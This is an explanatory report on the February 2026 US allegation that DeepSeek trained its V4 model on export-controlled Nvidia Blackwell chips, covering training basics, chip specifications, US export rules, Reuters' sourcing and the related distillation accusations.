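# The US allegation that DeepSeek trained a model on banned Nvidia Blackwell chips

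## DeepSeek, Nvidia's chips and how a model is trained

On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, the most advanced that the US company Nvidia then sold. US export controls bar Blackwell shipments to China, but the official thought the chips were probably in a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026).

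The chips are GPUs, which do many calculations in parallel and are the main hardware for training AI models. The model was V4, which DeepSeek released as a preview on 24 April 2026.

### The company

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou. Liang Wenfeng founded it in July 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, an algorithmic trading hedge fund he had co-founded about eight years earlier. Such firms often run their own data centres. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, High-Flyer had by mid-2022 acquired more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the best available at the time, and spent about $180 million on two data centres. Only four other Chinese companies, all big technology firms, owned that many. The first US controls on AI chips came in October 2022, so DeepSeek began with a large stock of Nvidia chips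 acquired before the controls.

Few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek before it released a model named R1 on 20 January 2025. Within a week its app was the most downloaded free app on Apple's US store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of market value in a single day. The low cost of training was part of the shock. DeepSeek reported in its paper on V3, the model R1 was built on, that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market. That is equal to running 1,000 chips for a little under four months, and at $2 per GPU-hour it would cost $5.6 million. This figure covers only the training run, not earlier experiments, salaries or the purchase of the hardware.

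CSIS considers the engineering behind these models genuine because researchers at US universities reproduced some of the results. But doubts about the hardware arose soon after the models appeared. In early 2025 the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, said High-Flyer and DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, including at least 10,000 H100s, which Nvidia could not legally sell in China. DeepSeek had an obvious reason not to disclose any such chips.

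### How a training run works

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a short program that specifies how to multiply and add them. Training a model means searching for good values for its weights. The larger version of V4 has 1.6 trillion weights.

Training starts with initialization, when software fills the model's weights with random numbers. The model produces gibberish at this point. The next stage, pretraining on text, takes up most of the computing in a typical large run. The program processes a passage and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). It then compares the prediction with the actual next token and calculates which small change to each weight would have made the right token more likely. It adjusts all the weights slightly in that direction and moves on to the next batch of text. In a comparison of its own servers' speed, Nvidia assumes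 15 trillion tokens of text for R1's pretraining.

A pretrained model can continue any text but is a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it to make successful approaches more likely. The company may then publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training. DeepSeek's models are called open-weight because the company publishes their weights for anyone to download and study.

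The published file does not record which chips produced it, but it may hold faint evidence of them, because training changes the initial random numbers without always erasing them. In November 2026 a forensic study, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, described recovering traces of the initial values from several Chinese models and matching them to types of chip. Such a match concerns only the chip used for initialization. As the study notes, it supports the inference that the same type of chip was also used for training, but does not prove it.

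A training run is easy to interrupt and move. Software saves the weights at intervals, and engineers can copy the saved file to another cluster and continue there. Some models also start from an earlier model's weights instead of random numbers. DeepSeek built R1 by training V3's weights further, so any trace of initialization in R1 would date from V3. "Trained on Blackwell chips" could therefore describe an entire run, only the pretraining, or a late stage of reinforcement learning.

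The official also alleged that the new model had probably relied on distillation of models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer puts many questions to the stronger model and trains the new model on the answers, so that it learns to answer in a similar way. Reuters loosely describes the technique as having an older and more powerful model judge the quality of a newer one's answers. Developers do use models to score answers, often in reinforcement learning, but in distillation the stronger model supplies the answers themselves. DeepSeek has openly distilled its own model R1. Alongside R1 it released smaller models, built on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen (both open-weight models), that it had trained on text generated by R1.

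Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, which still requires chips. Proof that DeepSeek distilled Claude or ChatGPT would show where it got some of its training data, but not whether it used Blackwell chips.

### Training a model and running it

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and answering a user's question only means passing the text through them, which engineers call inference. Chris McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that training needs both fast calculation and fast memory, while for inference the speed of the memory often matters more. McGuire worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and argues for keeping the export controls.

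Nvidia's H20, another chip made for China, has about 15% of the computing power of the H200, but its memory moves 4.0 terabytes a second, compared with 4.8 for the H200, according to Nvidia. A company with many H20s could serve many users but still struggle to train a leading model.

Weights are also portable, so a model trained on one maker's chips will run on another's with suitable software. Before V4 came out, DeepSeek gave the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a pre-release copy and several weeks to tune its software for the model, but had not given Nvidia or its US rival AMD the same opportunity, according to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*. V4's good performance on Huawei's chips is therefore no evidence against the official's claim that DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia's.

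### The chips

Nvidia brings out its data-centre chips in generations. Hopper dates from 2022 and Blackwell followed it. The products that matter to the case are these:

| Chip | Generation | Computing power per GPU (trillion operations a second) | Memory per GPU (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | Nvidia Hopper, made for China | close to the H100 | 80 |
| H20 | Nvidia Hopper, made for China | 148 | 96 |
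| H100 | Nvidia Hopper | 989 | 80 |
| H200 | Nvidia Hopper | 989 | 141 |
| B200 | Nvidia Blackwell | 2,250 | 180 |
| B300 | Nvidia Blackwell | 2,250 | about 260 |
| GB200 | Nvidia Blackwell, in racks | 2,500 | 186 |
| GB300 | Nvidia Blackwell, in racks | 2,500 | about 280 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | about 790 | 128 |

Computing power here means calculations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. Nvidia's headline figures are often twice as high because they assume that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros, which the chip can skip. For example, Nvidia lists 36,000 trillion operations a second for a board of eight B200s. Half of that, divided among eight chips, is 2,250 trillion each. The H100 and H200 have the same figure because they are the same processor with different memory, as the engineer Glenn Lockwood notes. The H20's numbers appear in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s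 China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, and the H800's memory appears in Chiao's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*.

The H800 differs from the H100 mainly in its slower links to other chips. Nvidia reduced their speed to stay under the export limits of October 2022. The analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that many of DeepSeek's techniques work around the slower links, and CSIS takes that as strong evidence that the company trained on H800s.

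The figure for Huawei's chip is an estimate. McGuire puts the Ascend 910C at 80% of the H200's computing power on paper, but adds that DeepSeek's researchers found it only about 60% as good in use. Software probably explains part of the difference, as the research group Epoch AI, which lists the 910C's memory as 128 GB, describes Huawei's programming tools as far less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek therefore has practical reasons to want Blackwells, since one B200 has nearly three times the computing power of a 910C on paper and better programming tools.

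Analysts who add up stocks of different chips usually convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. A B200 counts as roughly 2.3 and an H20 as 0.15. The unit ignores memory, software and the links between chips, so it works better for comparing national stockpiles than for predicting how long a particular training run would take.

Memory matters because a large model does not fit on one chip. At one byte per weight, storing a model with 1.6 trillion weights takes the memory of 20 H100s or nine B200s, and training needs several times that space for intermediate results. Because the model is split across many chips, they have to exchange data constantly.

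### Servers and racks

The official mentioned only "Blackwells" and did not say what kind of machine they were in. The smaller kind is a server with eight GPUs. Nvidia's *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2026) describes one with 1,440 GB of total GPU memory and a maximum power draw of about 14.3 kilowatts. Its GPUs communicate with each other over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, and with other servers over an ordinary data-centre network. By Nvidia's figures, the eight B200s share 14.4 terabytes a second of bandwidth among themselves but only 0.8 terabytes a second with the outside.

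A GB200 system is much bigger. Nvidia pairs two Blackwell GPUs with one general-purpose processor, called Grace, and builds 36 of these units into a liquid-cooled rack. Fast NVLink connections link all 72 GPUs, which have 13.4 terabytes of memory between them, and Nvidia markets the rack as one enormous GPU. Nvidia says the GB300 version raises the memory to 20 terabytes.

The rack helps most with mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek V3, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised blocks. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* explains that engineers can spread these blocks over dozens of chips without sending data across the slower network. Companies can also train such models on eight-GPU servers, as DeepSeek did with its H800s, but keeping the chips busy takes more work.

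A rack is also harder to hide or move. It weighs 1.36 tonnes and draws 120 kilowatts, according to TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like*, and it needs plumbing for the coolant. Nine B200 servers hold the same number of GPUs and use slightly more power, but they can be shipped separately and installed in different buildings, so a smuggler would presumably prefer them.

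### Four separate questions

Public argument about the case tends to run together four questions that need different evidence.

The published weights can, in principle, help determine whether DeepSeek used Blackwell chips for V4 at all.

The official said the chips were "likely" in Inner Mongolia. The model's weights are of little help in checking this, because a B200 does the same arithmetic in Malaysia as in China.

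The official declined to say how DeepSeek got access to the chips. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarised a December 2025 report by the technology news site The Information that buyers had installed the chips in data centres in countries where the sale was legal, waited for the equipment makers' inspections, then dismantled them and shipped them to China. A company can also use chips outside China by renting time on them over a network. US rules allowed Chinese companies to do that but not to own and operate the chips themselves, McGuire wrote after the H200 decision of December 2025. Another possibility is a purchase through a foreign subsidiary. In June 2026, Stanciuc's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (2026) reported that US officials worried a gap in the rules had let Chinese companies acquire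 Blackwells this way.

Whether anyone broke the law depends on where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them, and the wording of the rules at the time. Reuters wrote only that the training "could represent a violation". If DeepSeek rented Blackwells abroad, it may have trained V4 on them legally. If the chips reached Inner Mongolia, someone very probably broke US export law, but that could have been a reseller, a shipping agent or DeepSeek itself.

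## What US export rules said about Blackwell chips in February 2026

US rules require a licence to ship any chip above set performance limits to China, and they commit officials to refusing nearly all such licences. The rules do not ban Blackwell chips by name. They are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces.

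### How the regulations catch an AI chip

BIS lists controlled goods by classification number, and AI chips come under 3A090. Servers and other computers containing them come under related numbers, so building a Blackwell chip into a server does not exempt it from the controls. A licence requirement can apply to an export from the United States, a "reexport" from one foreign country to another, or an in-country transfer, which is a change of end use or end user within one country. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but the EAR also cover certain foreign goods that are the direct product of US technology or software.

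The main yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which datasheets count as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula. One can therefore calculate TPP by multiplying the datasheet's figure, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number. AI chips typically work about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so the result is about the same at either length. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both give a TPP of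 4,800.

The main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, and chips at or above it fall into the stricter category, 3A090.a. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls into that category if its performance density, which is its TPP divided by the area of its processor silicon in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. This second test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. A lower category, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92.

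If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the rules use its highest TPP. The figures must be for "dense" calculations, which don't include the speedup from skipping zeros that doubles many of Nvidia's headline numbers.

NVIDIA lists a board of eight B200s at 72,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, with zeros skipped. Without skipping zeros, the rate is half that, or 4,500 trillion for each chip. Multiplying 4,500 by 8 bits gives each B200 a TPP of 36,000. The rates for 16-bit numbers (2,250 × 16) and 4-bit numbers (9,000 × 4) give the same TPP. NVIDIA lists the H200 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, again with zeros skipped. Half of that is 1,979, which multiplied by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832.

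| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations (trillion a second) | TPP | TPP as a multiple of 4,800 | Memory bandwidth (GB a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 0.5 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 | 4,800 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 7.5 | about 8,000 |

The B300 has an even higher TPP. It is no faster than the B200 on 8-bit numbers, but Nvidia's dense figure for 4-bit numbers works out to 13,500 trillion operations per second per chip, which gives a TPP of 54,000.

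The H20's TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. To stay out of the lower category, the chip also needs a density under 3.2, which at this TPP requires a die area of more than 740 square millimetres. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures. The B200 is far above these limits, and the classification of Blackwell chips is not in dispute.

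### The controls up to the allegation

BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), to keep China from using them to develop weapons, surveillance systems and military AI. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced those limits with the present thresholds, which took effect on 17 November 2023. The new thresholds don't depend on link speed, so the H800's slower links no longer kept it exempt.

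The 2023 rule also introduced a headquarters test, which required a licence to supply advanced chips to any company based in China, or with an ultimate parent there, even if the buyer itself was in another country. Applications for China met a "presumption of denial", meaning that BIS refuses them unless the applicant can persuade it otherwise. Blackwell chips came on the market after these thresholds took effect, so DeepSeek could not have legally stockpiled them in China before the controls, the way High-Flyer did with its A100s.

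In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement for the most powerful chips to the whole world. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would repeal it. More than a year later, BIS had still not issued a replacement, according to *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). In February 2026, exporters therefore had to read the regulations alongside a press release about which parts BIS would not enforce.

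The administration's policy on sales to China also shifted during 2025. BIS sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence even for the H20, and the government later said it would grant those licences. On 12 August President Trump ruled out a deal over Nvidia's best Blackwell chip but said one was possible for a weakened version, suggesting that Nvidia might "take 30% to 50% off of it". Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, examined the likely product, which press reports called the B30A. They expected it to have half the performance of a B300 at about half the price, with a total processing performance (TPP) of around 30,000, more than 12 times that of an H20. By their estimate, a Chinese company would have paid only about 20% more for a B30A cluster than for a B300 cluster of equal computing power.

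Trump denied China the B30A in trade negotiations that autumn, according to IFP, the Washington think tank that had published the B30A analysis. On 8 December 2025 he instead announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, and its rival AMD the comparable MI325X, in return for a 25% cut for the US government, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra.

### The H200 rule and its conditions

BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The H200 still needed a licence. But BIS would now judge applications case by case, provided that the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and was already on sale in the United States. The applicant also had to meet a long list of conditions, including these:

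- exports to China would not delay any US customer's order or take up factory capacity needed for US customers
- the total computing power shipped to China would not exceed half of what the seller had shipped to US customers in the same product
- no military, intelligence or weapons user would get the chips or remote access to them
- the buyer would screen its own customers, and the applicant would give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and seven other places
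- a US laboratory with no stake in the sale would test samples from every shipment before it left the country

The B200 exceeded both numerical limits. A cut-down Blackwell designed for China might have met them, but not the requirement that the chip already be on the US market. The presumption of denial remained for everything outside the new policy. The law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that it also remained for H200s shipped to China from other countries.

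The rule contains no 25% fee. But another law firm's briefing, Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), reports that the government raised import tariffs at the same time on chips in the same performance range. Chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for the laboratory test, so the tariff was presumably the way to collect the president's 25%.

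H200 shipments were still stalled when the official spoke to Reuters in late February. The conditions explain part of the delay, because Nvidia needed details of the Chinese buyer's security, customer screening and remote users to complete an application, and BIS then had to decide on each case. Beijing's resistance was another obstacle. On the day BIS released the rule, Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had said China was "rejecting" the H200. Adamson and colleagues mention that Chinese regulators had already banned purchases of the H20 in 2025, ostensibly to help domestic chipmakers. It is hard to tell which obstacle mattered more, but in either case the H200 decision came too late to supply chips for the training run that the official described.

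### Why the training only "could" be a violation

The EAR regulate the supply of chips and certain services connected with them, but contain no rule against training a model on a Blackwell. Reuters' cautious wording, that the training "could represent a violation", therefore fits the law of the time.

Liability can also depend on what a person knew. Some licence requirements depend only on the product, the destination and the recipient. Anyone who ships the goods without a required licence is strictly liable, even if they had no idea where the chips would end up. Other provisions apply only to someone with "knowledge". Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* explains that this includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. A seller cannot avoid knowledge by deliberately not looking. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the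 EAR, reserves criminal punishment for wilful violations.

### Chips smuggled into China

If someone shipped Blackwells to Inner Mongolia without a licence, they broke the rules, whether the chips came directly from the United States or through a third country. BIS did not need to prove that the shipper knew the regulations or who the final user was. There is no sign that BIS had licensed any Blackwell for China, and the presumption of denial makes it unlikely.

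Other parties' liability is less clear. If a server maker sold Blackwell servers to a company in Malaysia with no Chinese parent, and that company took them apart and sent them to China, the Malaysian company would have made the illegal reexport. The original sale would have needed a licence only under the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had said it would not enforce. The server maker would therefore be at fault mainly if it knew, or had strong reason to suspect, what the buyer intended.

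In May 2025, BIS advised sellers to ask the data centre for a written assurance that it could run the servers, to visit it or send an independent auditor, and to examine whether its infrastructure was adequate for installations above 10 megawatts, according to A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded*. A server maker deceived by the temporary installations that The Information described would have a good defence, provided it had not ignored other warning signs.

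Middlemen and users come under a separate provision, General Prohibition Ten. It forbids anyone to proceed with a transaction knowing that a violation of the EAR has occurred or is about to occur, as Mondaq's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* explains. A shipping agent who knew what the crates contained could be liable, as could a company that only used or serviced the chips, if it knew they had been exported illegally. If DeepSeek kept Blackwells in its own data centre in China, it would have trouble claiming that it didn't know of a violation, since there was no ordinary legal way to get them there. But US authorities would still need evidence of what the company knew, and they have little power to enforce a penalty against a company in Hangzhou.

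### Chips bought abroad by a Chinese company's subsidiary

A Chinese company might instead have bought Blackwells through a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore and kept them there. Under the headquarters test of November 2023, the seller would have needed a licence because the subsidiary's ultimate parent was in China. But the non-enforcement announcement of May 2025 left it unclear whether BIS was still applying the test.

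The confusion arose because BIS had reorganised the regulations. The headquarters test was originally in section 744.23, which deals with end users, and applied when the seller had knowledge that the buyer was a Chinese company or had a Chinese parent. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the test for the most powerful chips, including Blackwells, into section 742.6 as part of the new worldwide licence requirement. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* points out that this removed the knowledge condition and made the seller strictly liable. Four months later, BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A seller could take that to mean the headquarters test had lapsed along with the rest of the rule.

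Stanciuc gives Alibaba as an example of a company that could have used the gap some US officials feared. Other officials denied that the gap had ever existed, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). BIS agreed with them on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which treats the license requirement as having been in force since 2023. Lawyers quoted in Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) also saw the guidance as more a clarification than a new restriction.

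The guidance came three months after the allegation, but earlier evidence also suggests that a licence was required. In its January 2026 rule on the H200, BIS said it was maintaining the presumption of denial for companies outside China whose headquarters or parent company is in China, which would make little sense if those companies didn't need licences. As the regulations were written, a seller that supplied Blackwells to DeepSeek's subsidiary without a licence in February 2026 was breaking them.

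Punishing that seller would be difficult, however, because it could argue that BIS had publicly promised not to enforce the relevant paragraph. A wilful violation would be hard to prove against a company that had relied on that promise. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, weakened the promise somewhat in May 2026. It found that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which could not formally take effect until the administration submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt expected little practical effect, because the office cannot force BIS to enforce anything.

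Like other buyers, the subsidiary and its parent would be liable if they knew the sale was illegal, and they could cite the same confusion as an excuse. If they then moved the chips to China, they would need a licence for that too, and doubts about the headquarters test would not excuse them.

### Chips used abroad by remote access

In February 2026, DeepSeek did not need a licence just to rent time on Blackwells in a foreign data centre. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes this gap. The EAR applied to chips when someone exported, reexported or transferred them, and BIS did not treat an ordinary rental as any of these. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS did not create a general licence requirement for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to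 Chinese companies until November 2026.

Even before then, a model's purpose could make the rental illegal. In a policy statement of 13 May 2025, BIS (2025) warned that a licence might be needed where someone knew that a model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This could apply to a company that sold chips to a data centre knowing that the data centre would train such a model for a Chinese customer. It could also apply to a data centre that switched its existing chips to that use, and to any American who helped with the training.

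The person had to know of the military or weapons purpose, or be aware of a high probability of it. Knowing that the customer was Chinese was not enough. Such knowledge would be difficult to show for a general-purpose model like V4. Anyone can download the weights, including the Chinese armed forces, but that possibility is much weaker evidence of a military purpose than a contract with a military laboratory would be.

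BIS had another way to act against DeepSeek. The same statement warned that BIS could add foreign companies to its Entity List for training models that could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Organisations on the list may receive controlled US goods only under licence. BIS could list a company on these grounds even if nobody had violated the EAR.

Renting the chips legally also did not make an earlier illegal purchase legal. If a Chinese cloud company owned the foreign data centre, the headquarters test had required the seller to get a licence to supply its Blackwells, whoever rented them afterwards.

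## What the official told Reuters, and how those named responded

Reuters published the official's allegation on Monday 23 February 2026 and had a fuller version out by the next morning. The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald carried an early version. Within days, Reuters returned to the official's account in a story about DeepSeek and Huawei, which the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard (2026) published. Both versions of the first story quote the official directly only once, on US policy: "we're not shipping Blackwells to China". The follow-up does not quote the official. Reuters paraphrased the rest of the official's account, so readers cannot always tell whether a "likely" came from the official or from an editor.

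| Claim | Wording on 23 February | Wording in the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained its latest model on Blackwell chips | stated flatly | stated flatly |
| The chips are in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia | "likely" | "a cluster in mainland China", with no "likely" |
| DeepSeek will remove technical signs of US chips | the US believes it will | DeepSeek "may seek to" |
| The model relied on distillation of US models | "likely" | not repeated |
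| DeepSeek will release the model soon | "as soon as next week" | no date |
| DeepSeek will say it trained the model on Huawei chips | not mentioned | DeepSeek "plans to publicly claim" it |

### What the claims amount to

The official's central claim was the firmest but also one of the vaguest. The official did not say how many chips DeepSeek used, when it used them, or for which stage of training. Reuters wrote in one sentence that the Blackwells "helped train" the model, which could mean they did only part of the work, but a reporter's paraphrase is weak evidence for that reading. Reuters did not name the model in its first story but called the coming release V4 in the follow-up. No other major DeepSeek model was due at the time, so the identification is fairly safe. But V4 came in more than one size, and the official did not say whether the claim covered all of them.

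Reuters' wording on the chips' location became firmer without any new evidence. The fuller text of the first story says the chips are "likely" in Inner Mongolia, but its last sentence refers without qualification to the government's confirmation of their use in DeepSeek's facility there. The follow-up mentions only mainland China, and says the training "appears to violate" US export controls, where the first story used the phrase "could represent" a violation. It hardly matters legally which province of mainland China the chips were in. In the early version published by Deccan Herald, the official ties the possible violation to DeepSeek's possession of the chips, not to the training. This fits the export rules better than the later versions do, because the rules govern the supply of chips.

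The official did not explain what the "technical indicators" were. They might have included a description of the hardware in DeepSeek's technical paper, or code written for Blackwell in the software published with the model. DeepSeek could easily leave both out. Traces in the weights would be harder to remove, because the company would first have to know they were there. The claim that DeepSeek would remove the indicators also makes the allegation harder to disprove, because if the company released a model with no sign of Blackwell chips, the official could say it had removed the signs as expected.

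The prediction that DeepSeek would credit Huawei's chips with the training was easier to check. Even if correct, it would prove little about Blackwells, because a company that really had trained on Huawei's chips would say the same thing. It was also a fairly easy guess, since Beijing was pressing Chinese companies to use domestic chips and DeepSeek had given Huawei several weeks' head start in preparing its software for V4.

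The predicted release date was wrong. DeepSeek published the V4 preview on 24 April, more than seven weeks after the start of the week Reuters mentioned. This is only weak evidence against the other claims, since companies often postpone releases. According to The Standard, V4 had been expected around the Lunar New Year, which fell on 17 February, so the official may have been repeating what the industry thought.

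### What the official would not say

The official declined to say how the US government had learned of the chips. Satellite images can show a data centre and its cooling equipment, and shipping records might show that Blackwell servers had reached China, but neither would show which model the chips were used to train. An informant or intercepted messages could show that, and only sources of that kind would be likely to reveal what DeepSeek planned to say in public. The claim about Huawei therefore suggests either that the government had access to people or communications inside DeepSeek, or that someone in Washington was guessing at the company's intentions.

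When asked how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, the official only restated US policy. If the chips were in Inner Mongolia, someone had brought them into China, so DeepSeek was not simply renting them abroad. Their location would not show who bought them, in which country, or whether the seller knew where they were going.

The official also declined to say how the news would affect the administration's decision on whether DeepSeek could buy H200s. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported the next day that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China. Reuters could not establish whether DeepSeek had approval to buy even the weaker H20 or AMD's comparable MI308, both of which the US had let back into China in 2025.

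### One unnamed official

Reuters knew the official's identity, and news agencies normally verify a source's position, so readers can be fairly sure that a senior member of the administration made these claims. Readers cannot tell which department the official worked for, or whether the official had read the underlying intelligence or only heard a summary of it. US intelligence agencies usually attach a level of confidence to their judgements, but Reuters reported none. Its phrase "the U.S. believes" could refer to a formal assessment by several agencies or to the prevailing view in one office.

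The official was also speaking during a dispute over whether to sell advanced chips to China. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that sales would weaken the incentive for Huawei and others to catch up. Their opponents feared that the chips would help the Chinese military. News that DeepSeek had banned chips was useful to the opponents, and two former Biden officials, McGuire and Saif Khan, cited it in the same Reuters story as a reason not to sell H200s to China. The story came out the evening before a House hearing on export enforcement. The allegation may still be true, but an official who speaks anonymously risks little by overstating a case, and nobody outside the government could question this one about the evidence.

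It is also unclear whether the official's account was independent of The Information's December 2025 report. The two accounts support each other if the government had its own intelligence, but they are closer to a single account if officials relied on the article or were among its sources.

The early text in Deccan Herald does not use the word "confirmation" and presents the whole story as "not previously reported". The fuller text credits The Information with the earlier report that DeepSeek had smuggled in chips for its next model, and says Reuters is the first to report the US government's "confirmation" that the company used them in Inner Mongolia. Reuters was using the word as journalists commonly do, to mean that an official had affirmed something already in the press. It did not mean that an agency had issued a finding, that prosecutors had brought charges, or that anyone had released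 evidence. A forensic study published by Unemployment Labs in November 2026 still described the allegations by officials and the press as having come without published technical evidence.

The official's account is detailed enough to be more than a rumour. It is good evidence that some people in the US government believed DeepSeek had trained on Blackwells, but on its own it is much weaker evidence that they were right.

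### The first responses

In a statement to Reuters, the Chinese embassy in Washington said Beijing opposes "overstretching the concept of national security", the "expansive use of export controls", "drawing ideological lines", and politicising economic, trade and technological issues. The embassy did not address whether DeepSeek had Blackwell chips.

Nvidia declined to comment. In December 2025, it had called smuggling of the kind The Information described "far-fetched" but promised to pursue any tip, according to ICT Business' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia*.

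Reuters first wrote that DeepSeek and the Commerce Department "did not immediately respond", then dropped "immediately" in the fuller version. DeepSeek's silence should not be read as an admission, because the company also did not answer when Reuters asked, for the follow-up, about giving Huawei early access to V4, a much less damaging subject. The Commerce Department's silence is more notable, because BIS is part of the department and would have had to license any legal shipment. But it is still weak evidence either way, since enforcement agencies often refuse to discuss matters they may be investigating.

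At the Chinese foreign ministry's daily briefing on 24 February, a Reuters reporter asked whether the allegation was accurate and whether Chinese firms had any way to use Blackwells without violating the controls. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied, "I'm not familiar with what you mentioned." Mao added that China had already made clear its position on US chip exports, but did not answer the second question, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 24, 2026* (2026).

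This was not a denial, but the ministry often answers this way. In November 2026, Mao gave almost the same answer when asked about reports that a Chinese university had bought several H200s despite the controls (Global Times, *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions*, 2026). By professing ignorance, a spokesperson avoids both confirming a report and denying something that might later prove true.

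### The distillation allegation

The official's claim that the new model had probably relied on distillation had more published support than the claim about chips. On the day of the Reuters story, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting capabilities from its model Claude. It said the three had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, including more than 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic also said some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which may be why Reuters described distillation as one model judging another's answers.

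DeepSeek's share was about 1% of the total. If an average exchange ran to 5,000 tokens, which is a generous guess, DeepSeek would have collected about 750 million tokens. Nvidia assumed that R1's pretraining used 15 trillion, which is 20,000 times as many. DeepSeek would have collected too little text to replace ordinary pretraining, although a small number of good answers can make a real difference in the later stages. The figures come from Anthropic's own logs, which outsiders cannot inspect, and Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and supports the export controls. The figures also don't show whether any of the material went into V4. The official named four US companies as targets, but Reuters mentioned matching allegations from only two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic.

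Bill Huizenga, the Republican who chaired the hearing on 24 February, offered weaker evidence. He said that a Chinese model released that month, which he did not name, had called itself Claude when asked to identify itself. The answer is suggestive, but a model can also pick up the name from the many conversations with Claude that people have posted online.

China's foreign ministry responded more sharply as the US government took up the accusation. When Agence France-Presse asked about Anthropic's charge on 24 February, Mao said only "I'm not familiar with that." In April the administration used a White House memo and a diplomatic cable to accuse Chinese companies of distillation. Another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the US claims "utterly groundless" on 24 April, the day DeepSeek released V4, according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026).

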